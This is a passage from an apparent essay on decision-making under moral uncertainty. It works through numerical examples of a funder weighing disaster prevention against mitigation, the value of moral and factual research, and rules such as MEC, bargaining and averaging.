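a gain of 6 percent. With a factor of 100, it rises from 6.14 to 6.73, or about 10 percent. The gain is 28 percent with a factor of 5, because the two projects are closer to a tie and the funder has more reason to doubt the current choice. Adding hybrid work reduces that gain to 16 percent, since a good compromise makes it less important to know which theory is true.

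Real research is worth less because it can give the wrong answer. The table shows the gain from a free study that identifies the true theory with a given reliability, again assuming that prevention and mitigation are the only options.

| Scale factor | Always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

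The zeros appear where no result would change the decision. With a factor of 1, a study that is right 90 percent of the time could raise the funder's suffering-focused credence from 30 to 79 percent, but mitigation becomes the better choice only above 85 percent.

MacAskill and colleagues reach higher figures for a foundation choosing between malaria nets and campaigns to free hens from cages. Its leader is 99 percent sure that improving the hens' lives has no value, and gives 1 percent credence to the view that a year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy year of human life. If the second view is right, the campaigns are 38 times as good as the nets. Learning for certain which view is right would be worth about 27 percent of her budget. The figure falls to 18.5 percent if the philosophical literature is right 90 percent of the time, 2.9 percent if it is right 75 percent of the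 time, and zero if it is right 70 percent of the time.

To estimate how reliable moral philosophy is, MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's mind and how much difference this made to one's decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people sometimes overreact to new arguments, but reply that people also cling to views they should give up. The funder can't get a number from either tendency, and the table shows that the difference between 75 and 90 percent reliability can matter a lot.

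Study also takes time, during which the funder may miss good projects. But the benefits may far outweigh these drawbacks. A few weeks of reading could teach the funder most of what they would learn in a year, and other donors could use the results. MacAskill and colleagues point out that foundations almost never pay for moral research, so some cheap and useful work may remain to be done.

Factual research can be more valuable than moral research. Suppose the scale factor is 100 and mitigation has a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. Learning whether mitigation works would raise the expected value by 36 percent, compared with 21 percent for learning which moral theory is true. With a factor of 1 or 5, learning whether mitigation works would add nothing, because prevention is the better project even if mitigation is certain to succeed.

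### Leaving the question to later generations

The funder could also focus on survival first and leave the moral question to later generations, who will know more. Gloor and Rozendal's objection applies again, because later generations may not be in control in the futures that matter most, and work to make a disaster less severe has to be done before it happens.

In the worked example, the argument for leaving the question for later makes little difference on the suffering-focused theory. If later generations in the good future were certain to remove all of its suffering, the value of that future would rise from 0 to 1, but the value of prevention would rise only from 0.05 to 0.06. Mitigation would still be worth 0.20. Leaving the question for later is a better argument against spending money now on the problems of a future that humans control, since people there could still fix them.

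### Uncertainty about the rules themselves

None of these tests shows which rule is correct, so the funder can still doubt the rule they use, then the rule they used to choose it, and so on. Even if MacAskill and colleagues are right that this regress ends somewhere, the funder can't tell from their reply where a good place to stop is.

There is not much evidence for any particular rule. Davis observes that philosophers mostly agree about what each rule implies and disagree about which implications are unacceptable. One person rejects MEC because tiny chances of enormous stakes can dominate it, while another accepts this for the sake of a consistent theory. He compares this to a field where researchers have disagreed for decades over ten rival accounts of how life began and have little prospect of decisive evidence. An outsider should not give any one of those accounts much more than 10 percent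 credence. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because some rules have defects that are easy to demonstrate. For example, My Favourite Theory is sensitive to how finely someone divides the theories.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports experiments comparing two ways of combining the preferences of different groups. One adds up the benefits, much as MEC does, and the other multiplies them, as in the Nash solution. Participants strongly preferred the compromises that came from multiplying. But they were judging compromises between groups of people, not between moral theories, so the result only weakly supports bargaining between theories.

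One way to stop the regress is to average across the rules only once, as the Cross-Cause Fund does. Rethink Priorities recommends giving no single rule more than 50 percent credence. But averaging can miss good compromises. If the funder is evenly divided between using MEC with a factor of 1, which puts everything into prevention, and with a factor of 100, which puts everything into mitigation, the average is an even split. That split is worse than hybrid work according to both theories. Anyone who averages allocations should therefore check afterward for an option that is better on every theory.

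Maximizing expected value across the rules would account for how much is at stake under each. But the funder would need to know how bad it is to violate one rule compared with another, which is the scale factor problem again at a higher level.

The disagreement may also shrink as the funder moves up the levels. Suppose one rule gives prevention 70 percent of the budget and another gives it 100 percent. A funder who weights the rules equally gets 85 percent, and one who gives the second rule 60 percent of the weight gets 88 percent. The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 3, which may not be worth arguing about further. This fails if one of the higher-level rules says to follow the single most credible rule, because that would restore the original gap.

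A funder can also stop investigating when the answer is no longer worth the cost of finding it. If the choice is between hybrid work, which the parliament recommends, and whatever MEC recommends, choosing hybrid work loses at most about 8 percent of the achievable value at any factor between 1 and 100, even if MEC is correct. It would therefore make no sense to spend a tenth of the budget settling that question.
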